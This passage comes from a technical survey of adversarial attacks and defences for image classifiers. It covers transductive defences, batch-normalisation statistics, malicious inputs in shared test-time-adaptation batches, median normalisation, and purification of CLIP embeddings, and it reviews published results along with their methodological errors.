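Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, describe the contest as a game. The attacker submits a batch U of altered images, the defender trains a model Γ(U) on it, and the score is the accuracy of Γ(U) on U. The attacker has to solve

maximise over U: the loss of Γ(U) on U.

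The batch appears twice, once as the test and once as the defender's training data. A batch that fools the current model may produce a new model that it doesn't fool. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore look for a batch that fools many versions of the model at once, since such a batch will probably fool the next version too. Their Greedy Model Space Attack works as follows:

1. Attack the static model to get a first batch.
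2. Run the defence on that batch and store the adapted model.
3. Attack all the stored models together, by raising either their average loss or the lowest of their losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the batch on which the newly adapted model did worst.

They tested Dent+ on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, using seven adversarially trained networks. The table shows those by Wu, Carmon, Hendrycks, Wong, Ding and their colleagues. "Direct" means AutoAttack run through Dent, and "transferred" means AutoAttack computed on the static model. The fifth column gives the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks with the images in their natural order.

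| Network | Static model | Dent, direct | Dent, transferred | Dent, strongest attack | Dent, sorted batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 58.0% | 78.8% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| Carmon | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| Hendrycks | 51.8% | 77.2% | 58.4% | 54.2% | 48.1% |
| Wong | 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Ding | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.1% | 35.0% |

Against the strongest attack, Dent's effect on the seven networks ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. The attack that ignored the defence did far better than the one that computed gradients through it, which is a standard sign that those gradients are misleading.

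The new attack was unnecessary against Dent, because ordinary PGD, computed on the static model and then transferred, came within a point of the strongest result on every network. Success depended on how confident the wrong answers were. AutoAttack stops altering an image once the network misclassifies it, so the image may lie just across the boundary, where a small adjustment can restore the correct answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues ran PGD 14 times for each image, with 100 steps each time, and kept the version with the most confident wrong answer, which entropy minimisation then mostly reinforces.

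For the last column, the attacker collected up to 256 images, sorted them by label and sent them in batches. Dent then did worse than the static model on all seven networks, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. The term that spreads predictions over the classes is a likely cause, because it assumes a balanced batch, and a sorted batch contains only about half the classes. Sorting might also reduce accuracy on clean images, but the paper does not report results for sorted clean images.

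The greedy attack defeated another defence in the study, which trained a new network for each batch so that its features would be similar on training and test images. On CIFAR-10, that defence kept 54.0% accuracy under a simpler attack that targets only the latest model, but 5.5% under the greedy one. The defence that survived repeats adversarial training from scratch, with new random numbers, after the attacker has moved. It raised accuracy from 45.3% to 54.1% under the strongest attack. The attacker cannot know the new weights, but the defender has to train a whole network for every batch.

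### James–Stein shrinkage

Estimates of means and variances from a small batch are noisy. A classical result by James and Stein offers an improvement: when someone estimates three or more means at once, pulling all the sample means toward zero lowers the expected total squared error. Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, apply this to the C channels of a layer, together with a related correction for the variances:

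μ′ = (1 − (C − 2)·s²/‖μ‖²)·μ and σ²′ = n/(n + 1)·σ² + k·V.

Here μ is the vector of channel means, s² is the variance of those means, n is the number of values per channel, V is the geometric mean of the channel variances, and k is a small constant. With 10 channels, ‖μ‖² = 20 and s² = 0.5, every mean shrinks by 20%.

According to their theorem, the shrunken means keep their advantage under attack. The theorem assumes that the clean observations are Gaussian and that the attack adds noise that is independent of them, has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian (large values are at least as rare as under some Gaussian). The limit on the attacker makes the noise at the image sub-Gaussian, since bounded noise is always sub-Gaussian once centred, but it doesn't guarantee independence or a mean of zero. An attacker computes each change from the image it will alter, so the change is not independent, and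 the shared shifts that Awais and colleagues measured do not average to zero. The published proof also applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. It needs the average of 1/X to be at most 1 divided by the average of X, but the inequality shows that it is at least that.

Even a correct theorem about how accurately the layer estimates the clean mean would not explain why batch statistics were attractive as a defence. In the three-image example, the clean mean is 0, so subtracting a perfect estimate of it leaves the attacker's shift of 2 in place. Subtracting the batch mean removes the shift because the batch mean is a bad estimate of the clean mean.

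On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-9 and batches of 32, shrinkage raised clean accuracy from 79.2% to 80.9%. At ε = 0.03, it raised accuracy under FGSM from 0.3% to 42.7%, and under PGD from 0.1% to 27.5%. The PGD attack took five steps of 1/255, so it could move at most 5/255 from its starting point, less than the limit of about 8/255. Ivolgina and colleagues don't specify whether the tested networks used batch or stored statistics, or whether the attack used the same statistics.

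They also tested random noise, which they describe as similar to sub-Gaussian. But their formula for it gives a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no finite variance, so the theorem does not cover this experiment. With 3% noise, accuracy fell to 29.8% with ordinary batch normalisation and 60.7% with shrinkage.

The corrections also look too small to explain such gains. The constant k is at most about 4/n. For a batch of 32 and feature maps of 32 by 32 positions, n is 32,768, so the added term is about 0.01% of the typical variance. The correction to the means is just as negligible if s² measures their sampling error. If s² instead measures how much the means differ between channels, the formula can shrink the means almost to zero, so the layer barely centres its input.

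## Serving one input at a time, and batches that contain an attacker

Awais and colleagues measured the benefit of batch statistics using batches of 128 images, all attacked. A deployed classifier rarely receives such batches. It may have to classify images one at a time, or its batches may contain a few attacked images among many clean ones from other users.

### How much of an attack the batch mean removes

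Suppose an attack adds a to one channel in a fraction f of the inputs in a batch. The batch mean rises by f·a, and the layer subtracts that amount from every input. The attacked inputs keep a shift of (1 − f)·a, and the clean inputs acquire a shift of −f·a. (The variance changes too, but that only rescales all the inputs by the same factor.)

At f = 1, recentring returns the attacked inputs to their clean values. With one attacked input among 100 and a = 2, the mean rises by only 0.02, so recentring removes 1% of the attacked input's shift and leaves 1.98. At f = ½ with the same a, recentring halves the attacked inputs' shift to 1 but moves the clean inputs by −1.

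In a batch of one, subtracting the mean removes the clean value along with the whole shift, so a fully connected layer outputs only its offset β. Images of a horse and a truck then produce the same activations, and the classifier gives every input the same answer unless some connection bypasses the layer.

A convolutional layer can still compute a mean and standard deviation for each channel from a single image, by averaging over positions. Suppose a channel takes the values 3, 3, 5 and 5 at four positions. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. An image with the values 13, 13, 15 and 15 gives exactly the same result. With a stored mean of 8 and a stored standard deviation of 5, the two images would instead give different results: −1, −1, −0.6, −0.6 and 1, 1, 1.4, 1.4. Single-image statistics therefore cancel an attack that shifts a whole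 channel by the same amount, but they also discard the channel's overall level, which the network learned to use during training.

### The same input in different company

The answer to one input also depends on the rest of the batch. For example, a classifier might subtract the batch mean from a single feature and output the sign of the result. An image whose feature is 3 would then get a positive answer in a batch with images at 0, 1 and 2, where the mean is 1.5, but a negative answer in a batch with images at 4, 5 and 8, where the mean is 5. An engineer would need the whole batch to reproduce a disputed answer.

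The mix of classes matters for the same reason. If a feature is 3 for horses and 0 for everything else, a horse is 2.7 above the batch mean when a tenth of the batch are horses. In a batch of only horses, every horse is at the mean and the feature disappears. Sorting attacked images by label had a similar effect on Dent, the defence that retrains its normalisation layers on the test batch, lowering the accuracy of the five networks listed earlier by a further 4 to 9 points.

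In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy at five batch sizes on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They made about 20% of each batch malicious. The table gives accuracy on the remaining inputs.

| Batch size | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 69.0% | 40.2% |
| 128 | 66.9% | 37.7% |
| 64 | 65.0% | 32.9% |
| 32 | 59.3% | 26.3% |
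| 16 | 50.2% | 16.9% |

With 200 inputs and no attacker, accuracy was 85.1% and 59.9%. The table combines the effects of the attacker and small batches, so it doesn't show the effect of small batches alone. But when the attacker aimed at a single input, the attack's success rate hardly depended on batch size (84% to 88% on CIFAR-10-C). Noisier statistics probably account for part of the decline in accuracy.

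### Blending stored and batch statistics

A defender can compromise between the two kinds of statistics. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*, use

μ = ρ·μ_batch + (1 − ρ)·μ_stored and s = ρ·s_batch + (1 − ρ)·s_stored,

where s is the standard deviation and ρ lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 the layer uses fixed statistics, and at ρ = 1 it uses batch statistics. Nandy and colleagues recommend a larger ρ for larger batches, because those give better estimates.

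Blending the batch statistics with the stored ones preserves the input's information in a batch of one, but removes none of the attack. In a fully connected layer, μ_batch is the input's own value h and s_batch is zero. The numerator h − μ becomes (1 − ρ)(h − μ_stored), and the denominator becomes (1 − ρ)·s_stored. For any ρ below 1, the factors of 1 − ρ cancel and the layer gives the same output as with fixed statistics. In a large batch where every input carries the same shift, blending removes a fraction ρ of that shift.

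Nandy and colleagues re-estimated the statistics of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Two of the networks were adversarially trained. ImageNet-C is the corrupted version of ImageNet. The table lists accuracy with fixed statistics first, then with re-estimated statistics.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% → 74.4% | 39.0% → 49.0% | 0.3% → 7.7% | – |
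| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 4/255 | 62.8% → 60.8% | 32.2% → 51.7% | 0.4% → 44.9% | 34.2% → 41.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit 3 | 59.8% → 58.3% | 31.3% → 50.3% | 0.9% → 47.3% | 35.4% → 37.0% |

The gains under noise and corruption are large, but they come from the favourable case where every image in the batch has the same problem. The gains under attack are less certain. Nandy and colleagues built the attack by averaging gradients over ten versions of the network, each adapted to a batch with random changes. The final batch contained adversarial changes, so its statistics differed from those the attacker had used, which makes the test partly a transfer attack. When Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network through its actual batch statistics, using those statistics lowered accuracy by two points.

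### A procedure for a single image

Re-estimation needs many test images with the same problem, preferably from several classes. In *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Nandy and colleagues note that a web service that keeps no record of past requests may not have them, and that a self-driving car may not see a varied enough set. Their alternative uses images that the defender has chosen in advance:

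1. Keep a varied set of clean images.
2. Estimate a suitable noise level σ for the test image.
3. Add Gaussian noise of that level to the clean set, and compute the normalisation statistics from the result.
4. Freeze those statistics, classify many noisy copies of the test image, and return the most frequent class.

The last step is randomised smoothing, an existing technique that comes with a guarantee. If noisy copies fall in the top class with probability p_A and in the runner-up with probability p_B, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

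R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The guarantee assumes the same σ for every image within that distance, so a method that picks σ separately for each image has to ensure this as well.

On CIFAR-10, a network adversarially trained under an ℓ2 limit had an average certified radius of 0.367. Choosing a noise level for each image raised it to 0.702, and also adapting the statistics raised it to 1.102. For a network already trained on noisy adversarial images, adapting the statistics lowered the radius from 0.965 to 0.908.

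The procedure works on a single image because the defender adds the noise and can add the same noise to the clean set. The defender can't do this with an attacker's shift, which is unknown in advance. The procedure increases the certified radius but doesn't change the network's ordinary accuracy under attack.

### Malicious inputs in a shared batch

When inputs share statistics, one person's inputs can change another person's answer. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) examines this risk. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to unlabelled test inputs, such as photographs taken in fog. Its simplest form recomputes the batch normalisation statistics. Tent, another common method, also trains the scales and offsets to lower the entropy of the predictions, as Dent does.

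In this threat model, the attacker adds a limited number of inputs to the same batch as the victim's image, without altering that image. The added inputs shift the means and variances in every normalisation layer, which changes how the network processes the other inputs. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's weights and can read the other inputs in the batch, as a malicious insider might, but has no access to the training data. In the main tests, the malicious inputs could be any valid images.

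The table shows how often the attacker made the network assign a chosen wrong label to one chosen input, in batches of 200.

| Test images | Malicious share | Batch statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10% | 55.5% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10% | 93.7% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 99.5% | 98.7% |

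On ImageNet-C, five malicious inputs out of 200 were usually enough for a targeted attack to succeed. An attacker could also lower accuracy across the whole batch. With batch statistics, making 20% of the inputs malicious cut accuracy on the others from 89.3% to 72.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 65.5% to 41.6% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, making 10% malicious cut it from 52.2% to 21.0%. A targeted attack can also be hard to notice. In one CIFAR-10-C test, it succeeded on more than 75% of its targets while lowering accuracy on the other inputs by only about 2%.

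Limiting the malicious images to changes of 8/255 didn't prevent the attack. On ImageNet-C, 32 such images in a batch of 200 brought the success rate close to 100%. A network with fewer normalisation layers was somewhat safer. When 20% of the images in a CIFAR-10-C batch were malicious, the attack succeeded on 79% of targets for a VGG-19 with 16 normalisation layers, compared with 93% for a ResNet-26 with 28.

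Adversarially trained networks resisted small numbers of malicious inputs much better, but 32 in a batch of 200 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues also tried blending, using variances instead of standard deviations. An attacker who shifts the batch mean by f·a shifts the blended mean by only ρ·f·a. With ρ = 0.4 and an adversarially trained network, 20 malicious inputs succeeded on about 20% of targets, and accuracy on corrupted images hardly fell. Using stored statistics in the last few layers, where the attack has the most effect, helped further. More malicious inputs could still defeat these measures.

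Later studies relaxed the assumption that the attacker can read the other inputs. In an attack by Tianshuo Cong and colleagues, described by HKUST(GZ) (2024), the attacker prepares inputs on a surrogate model. As few as ten of these inputs reduced an adapting model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) also assumes the attacker cannot see other people's inputs, and finds existing adaptation methods more robust than earlier work suggested.

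### Median batch normalisation

Park and colleagues replace the batch mean with the median. For each channel, they take the median η of the values h at all positions of all images in the batch, and measure the spread as the mean of (h − η)².

A single malicious input can move a mean by any amount. If m of n values each lie a distance L above the clean mean, the overall mean rises by (m/n)·L. The median stays within the range of the clean values as long as fewer than half of all values are malicious. For clean values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a malicious value of 100, the mean is 22 and the median is 3.

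Malicious values can still shift the median. If they make up a fraction q of all values and all lie above the clean ones, the median sits at the 0.5/(1 − q) quantile of the clean values. For Gaussian values and q = 20%, that is the 62.5th percentile, about 0.3 standard deviations too high. At q = 40%, the median is almost one standard deviation too high.

The spread is still calculated with a mean, so it lacks this protection. In the example, the malicious value raises the standard deviation to about 43, so the clean values 1 to 4 are normalised to between −0.05 and 0.02. With an ordinary mean as the centre, they would all be close to −0.5. The median moves them back to around zero but leaves them close together. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread. This reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C to 2.9%, but on ImageNet-C it cut accuracy without an attack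 from 33.4% to 14.9%.

The results below compare ordinary batch statistics, listed first, with statistics that use the median for the centre only. Each batch had 200 inputs, of which 20% were malicious on the CIFAR datasets and 10% on ImageNet-C.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy on other inputs, attacked | Success of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 85.1% → 84.8% | 69.0% → 77.7% | 83.9% → 19.2% |
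| CIFAR-100-C | 59.9% → 59.2% | 40.2% → 51.5% | 91.8% → 2.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 33.4% → 30.5% | 18.5% → 30.3% | 97.8% → 0.4% |

The success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C rose from 7% when 5% of the batch was malicious to 38% when 40% was. The median also helped in tiny batches. On street scenes, where the network labels every pixel, attacks using one malicious image in a batch of three succeeded 69% of the time with ordinary batch statistics and never with the median.

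These success rates may understate what a stronger attack could achieve. The median's derivative is zero with respect to every value except the middle one, so an attacker who differentiates through it gets little information. This is a form of obfuscated gradient. Park and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that kept the median of the malicious values close to the clean median, but against Tent with the median it succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for their standard attack. Croce and colleagues pointed out about other defences that an adaptive attack is a poor test if it does worse than the standard one.

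Using the median also undermines the original reason for using batch statistics as a defence. When a minority of inputs carries a shared shift, the median barely moves, which protects the other inputs in the batch but leaves almost all of the shift in the attacked ones.

### Targeted attacks and robust ensembling in 2026

*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a more selective attack, in which only inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small printed patch, receive the attacker's label. Other predictions stay close to normal. The attacker knows the original model's weights but doesn't see other people's inputs or know which adaptation method the service uses. Across five adaptation methods and two triggers, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of triggered inputs from CIFAR-10-C and 88% to 97% of those from ImageNet-C.

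Those figures assume that the attacker controls half of every batch, which is far more than Wu and colleagues assumed. When the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, the average success rate was about 60%, and when it was mostly near 10%, the rate was about 38%. The two older attacks in the same comparison succeeded only about 9% and 14% of the time in the evenly varied test. An attacker would find it hard to reach a 50% share on a service that mixes requests from thousands of customers. It would be easier on a service that has few customers or lets an attacker open many accounts.

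Several defences failed against the attack. Some adaptation methods discard inputs on which the network is unsure, but the network was more confident about the malicious inputs than about ordinary ones. Averaging the model's weights over time cut the attack's success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the malicious images raised it back to about 41%. With median normalisation, the attack still succeeded 72% to 84% of the time on CIFAR-10-C when half the batch was malicious. The median's guarantee no longer holds at that share, so the result doesn't refute Park and colleagues' claim about malicious minorities. It does confirm that an attacker can avoid the median's useless gradient by preparing the images on a network with ordinary batch normalisation. Repeating that transferred attack with 10% or 20% of the batch malicious would test the median better.

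*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) addresses a different problem, that of classifying the attacked inputs themselves correctly. Its method, SAFER, makes four randomly altered copies of each image, and the alterations always include some blurring or removal of fine detail. It compares the features of the original and the four copies, drops the version that agrees least with the others, and averages the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree. The adaptation method then learns from this average.

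On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, SAFER raised Tent's accuracy from 27.8% to 79.8% when every image was attacked, and lowered its clean accuracy only from 85.4% to 84.6%. The attacks were of size 8/255 and computed on a separate surrogate network. Compressing each image as a JPEG achieved most of the same gain, with 75.8% accuracy under attack. On OfficeHome, a dataset of household and office objects, SAFER's clean accuracy was about five points lower than Tent's for two of the four image styles. SAFER also runs five versions of every image through the network.

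Koziak and Guo limit their claim to transfer attacks, and their tests don't support a broader one. On the paintings in PACS, accuracy was 73.1% under transferred PGD and 73.3% under transferred AutoAttack, so using a stronger attack on the surrogate did not lower accuracy further. But an attacker who knew about the random copies and averaged gradients over eight of them reduced accuracy to about 6% or 7%. The method also computes the weights of the five versions from the whole batch, so the result for one input can still depend on the others.

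### Choices for a deployed system

Large batches give accurate statistics, but the operator must wait for enough inputs, which should cover many classes. Someone also has to confirm that the inputs are trustworthy. Keeping each customer's inputs in separate batches would stop one customer from changing another's answers, but would make batches smaller and less varied. The operator could also serve a single request by filling the rest of the batch with its own clean images, but with 99 such images and one attacked input, the mean again removes only 1% of the attack, so the operator might as well use fixed statistics.

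Blended statistics need the least extra computation of these options, since they require no retraining and no second network. Lowering the weight ρ reduces an attacker's influence on other people's inputs, but it also reduces, by the same proportion, the correction of a shift that all the inputs share.

Lo and Patel take their statistics from a second network, called a substitute model. This avoids dependence on other people's inputs only if the substitute model computes the statistics for each input separately.

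Normalising each input separately removes the risk from a shared batch. Wu and colleagues left single-input adaptation methods out of their study for this reason, though they note that such methods usually perform worse than batched ones. Switching an existing network from batch normalisation changes what every later layer receives, so the operator would normally have to retrain it. Xie and Yuille's results with group normalisation suggest that the disadvantage can be small for a new network.

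## Projection in the embedding space of CLIP

The next group of defences processes each image on its own, which avoids the risks of a shared batch. They protect CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding in the same space. Training on pairs of images and captions brings matching embeddings close together. The image embedding is the last activation of the image network.

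To classify an image, the user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a horse", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction. If z is the image embedding and t_c the caption embedding for class c, the score is

cos(z, t_c) = zᵀt_c / (‖z‖·‖t_c‖).

CLIP needs only new captions to handle new classes, so one trained model serves many tasks. Adversarial training can damage this generality, which is one reason to correct CLIP at inference instead. Over 13 datasets, CLIP averaged 73.1% clean accuracy, while two versions adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet averaged 61.1% and 54.2%.

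### Why purify an embedding

CLIPure (2025) moves the image embedding toward more probable embeddings before CLIP compares it with the captions. Its developers chose this space on the basis of a quantity they call purification risk, which compares the process of attacking an image with the process of cleaning it. Their formula is

risk = ½σ²Δt · E‖∇log p(x_adv)‖² − KL(attacked ‖ clean).

Here σ² is the strength of the random noise in the process and Δt is the process's short duration. The first term is small where the log-probability changes gently around attacked examples. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of attacked examples differs from that of clean ones. The developers found that this divergence is several orders of magnitude larger in CLIP's embedding space than in pixel space, and concluded that purification should be easier there.

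The derivation has a sign error. It takes the logarithm of a product of two ratios but subtracts one of the resulting logarithms instead of adding it. With the sign corrected, a larger divergence raises the risk. A large divergence does make attacked embeddings easy to recognise, provided the attacker doesn't try to reduce it, but recognising an attacked embedding doesn't show where it was before the attack.

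### How CLIPure moves the embedding

There are two versions, which differ only in how they estimate the log-probability of an embedding:

- CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model of CLIP image embeddings, taken from the image generator DALL-E 2. It adds noise to z and asks the model to predict that noise. The smaller the squared error, the more probable the embedding.
- CLIPure-Cos uses no generative model. It takes cos(z, b) as the log-probability, where b is the embedding of the unfinished caption "a photo of a", which lies near the centre of the class captions.

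Both then follow the same procedure:

1. Split z into its length r and its direction u = z/‖z‖.
2. Estimate log p(z) and compute its gradient with respect to u.
3. Replace u by u + η·gradient, with a step size η of 30, and set z = r·u.
4. Repeat ten times from step 1, then classify the final embedding by its nearest caption.

The split matters because cosine similarity ignores length. When the developers updated z without the split, they struggled to get robust accuracy above 10% on ImageNet.

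The next table gives the results as first published, for ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attack ran 100 steps of AutoAttack's APGD and was supposed to account for the defence. DiffPure and LM-EDM purify pixels with diffusion models and protect other classifiers. The times are averages over 100 CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Time per image |
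|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 95.2% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.36 ms |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 44.4% | 2,220 ms |
| LM-EDM | 87.9% | 71.7% | 69.7% | 18.7% | 250 ms |
| CLIPure-Diff | 95.2% | 88.0% | 73.1% | 65.0% | 10 ms |
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.6% | 91.1% | 76.3% | 72.6% | 0.41 ms |

On these figures, CLIPure-Cos was more accurate than either pixel-space method, with and without an attack, and hundreds or thousands of times faster.

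### The missing gradient

The robust accuracies were wrong. Each purification step already contains a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through the step needs second derivatives. For the plain update z ← z + η∇log p(z), the derivative of the new z with respect to the old one is

I + η·∇²log p(z),

where I is the identity matrix. The software library PyTorch treats the inner gradient as a constant unless the programmer sets an option, which drops the second term. CLIPure's developers had left that option off, so their attack received an incomplete gradient.

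Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the option on. Robust accuracy fell from 91.1% to 0.0% for CLIPure-Cos and from 88.0% to 0.0% for CLIPure-Diff. They point out that averaging over many draws of the noise doesn't repair an incomplete gradient, so a test can look thorough and still miss the problem. They don't conclude that optimising at inference can't work, and in their comparison of pixel-space methods on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 57.03% accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients.

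In an appendix, CLIPure's developers have since acknowledged the mistake. One warning sign in the original results was that CLIPure-Diff's score on a dataset of car photographs rose from 65.9% at ε = 2/255 to 66.3% at 4/255, even though the larger limit permits every attack that the smaller one does. The developers had attributed this to randomness.

Under the gradient-free Square Attack at ε = 8/255, CLIPure-Cos scored 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and CLIPure-Diff averaged 59.9% over 13 datasets. The appendix describes CLIPure-Diff as exceedingly robust, although BPDA cut its accuracy to 0.1%. The 59.9% therefore reflects how weak Square Attack is against this defence. CLIPure-Diff draws fresh noise for every query, which probably disrupts a search that compares one score with the next.

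The 59.9% doesn't show an advantage over adversarial training either, because the test seems to have used the ordinary CLIP weights in place of the adversarially fine-tuned ones. The same table lists the two fine-tuned versions of CLIP at about 4%, and gives both a clean accuracy of 73.45%, almost the same as plain CLIP's. Their clean accuracies also match each other on every dataset, although earlier in the paper they were 61.1% and 54.2%.

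### Why the cosine version changes almost nothing

The gradient of cos(u, b) is perpendicular to u, and its length is the sine of the angle between u and b, so a step size of 30 overshoots badly. If z starts about 78° from b (a cosine of 0.2), the first step carries it past b to 10° on the far side. The second brings it back to 69° on the original side, and after ten steps it is at 58° on that side. The developers attribute the survival of clean accuracy under such large steps to this oscillation.

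It also accounts for the lack of robustness. Every step adds a multiple of b and rescales the result, so the embedding never leaves the plane that contains z and b. If z and b have length 1, the result after ten steps in this example is 0.87z + 0.35b, and class c gets a score proportional to

0.87·zᵀt_c + 0.35·bᵀt_c.

Since b is about equally similar to every class caption, the second term hardly affects the predicted class, so CLIPure-Cos mostly returns the same answer as CLIP, whether right or wrong. In the Square Attack test it averaged 3.56%, against 3.61% for CLIP without a defence. An odd number of steps would leave a negative multiple of z and roughly reverse the ranking. A small step size wouldn't help, because the cosine is highest at b, which makes the "manifold" of this version a single direction that is the same for every image.

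*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) projects the image embedding z onto a subspace spanned by the main directions of the class captions. Projecting onto the full span of the captions would not change their ranking, because (Pz)ᵀt_c = zᵀt_c whenever P is an orthogonal projection and the caption embedding t_c lies in its subspace. Any gain must therefore come from leaving out some directions, or from the method's later stage, which matches image features with text descriptions of each class.

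### Backdoor as Probe: an alarm inside the network

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an earlier activation and correct only the images that look suspicious. A backdoor is normally a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network so that a certain trigger produces an output the attacker chose. Here the defender plants the backdoor, and attacks should set it off by accident.

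The defender runs 1,000 clean ImageNet images and their PGD-attacked versions through CLIP and records the activation h that enters one linear map W in the sixth layer. The trigger t is built from the average difference between attacked and clean activations, restricted to the 256 input directions in which clean activations have the least energy. The target y comes from an arbitrary phrase, "a white teapot", restricted in the same way to 32 output directions. The defender then changes the weights once:

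W′ = W + y·tᵀ/‖t‖².

This is the smallest change to W that adds y to the output when the input is t. For any activation h, the output along y grows by (‖y‖/‖t‖) times the component of h along t. This factor is 8 for the published lengths, ‖y‖ = 40 and ‖t‖ = 5. The detector flags an image x if the output along y, p(x), is at least 1.93. If p(x) was close to zero before the edit, a component of 0.25 along t is enough for the detector to flag the image.

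The probe thus amplifies the kind of off-manifold component that PCA would discard. Its response is a linear function of h, so a defender could compute it without editing the network. The choice of phrase also matters little, since "a cute cat" and two other phrases gave nearly the same accuracy.

A flagged image x goes through two escape steps and one repair step, each of which changes the pixels by up to 2/255, within a total limit of 4/255. The search starts from a small random change ξ. The escape steps increase

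‖f(x + ξ) − f(x)‖²,

where f is the image encoder, and so push the embedding away from where the attack put it. The repair step uses the principal subspace of the clean activations in the sixth layer, like the linear subspaces in the earlier defences. If e is the part of the activation outside this subspace, the step reduces

‖e‖² − 0.05·cos(e, v),

where v is the average direction of e on clean images. The second term favours leaving the subspace in the direction that clean activations usually do.

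### Changing the image instead of the activation

The repair step in Backdoor as Probe changes the image to reduce the activation's distance to a learned surface, rather than projecting the activation onto that surface. A direct projection would subtract e from the activation with one matrix calculation and make the distance exactly zero, but the later layers would then receive a vector that perhaps no image produces. Changing the image ensures that some image produces the activations in every layer. However, this requires extra forward and backward passes through the network, and one step of 2/255 can only reduce the distance, not bring it to zero.

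Most of the method's gain in accuracy depends on the escape steps, which move the embedding away from its attacked position in no particular direction. Averaged over 16 datasets at ε = 1/255, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 1.0% without a defence, 21.3% when the correction used the distance alone, 22.3% with the clean direction added, and 52.3% with the escape steps as well. The comparison includes neither the escape steps alone nor a direct projection of the embedding, so it doesn't show how much the subspace adds to the escape steps or whether changing the image works better than projection.

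Backdoor as Probe lowered accuracy on clean images from 63.6% to 61.1%. R-TPT, a competing defence that adjusts the captions for each image and combines predictions from many altered copies, scored 63.3% on clean images and 51.2% on attacked ones, but took 176 milliseconds per image. Backdoor as Probe took 3.75 milliseconds for a clean image and 57 milliseconds for an attacked one. Under a stronger attack, AutoAttack's targeted APGD at ε = 4/255, R-TPT overtook Backdoor as Probe on most datasets. Backdoor as Probe led on general object recognition, with 35.3% against 28.4%, but on fine-grained classes such as car models and flowers it scored 17.4% and R-TPT scored 42.8%.

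The standard attacks in these tests target the edited network but ignore the detector and the correction. Wang and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the detector and maximises

classification loss − β·max(0, p(x) − 1.93).

On ImageNet at ε = 1/255, robust accuracy fell from 39.6% at β = 0 to 27.2% at β = 0.1. It rose to 34.7% at β = 1 because the attack put too much weight on avoiding detection.

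This attacker still ignores the escape and repair steps, so 27.2% is an upper limit. Including them may not be difficult, because each step uses only the sign of a gradient, which stays the same under most tiny changes to the image. An attacker could therefore treat the finished correction as a constant and average over random starting points. Croce and colleagues broke closed-loop control with much the same shortcut.

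### When to leave an image alone

A detector is useful because corrections harm clean images. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) measured this harm for several defences, including Test-Time Counterattack (TTC), which consists of little more than the escape steps. Applying TTC to every image cut clean accuracy from 76.1% to 21.3%.

TTC has its own detector, or gate. It adds weak noise to the image and measures the drift, the distance that the embedding moves:

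drift(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x + noise)‖.

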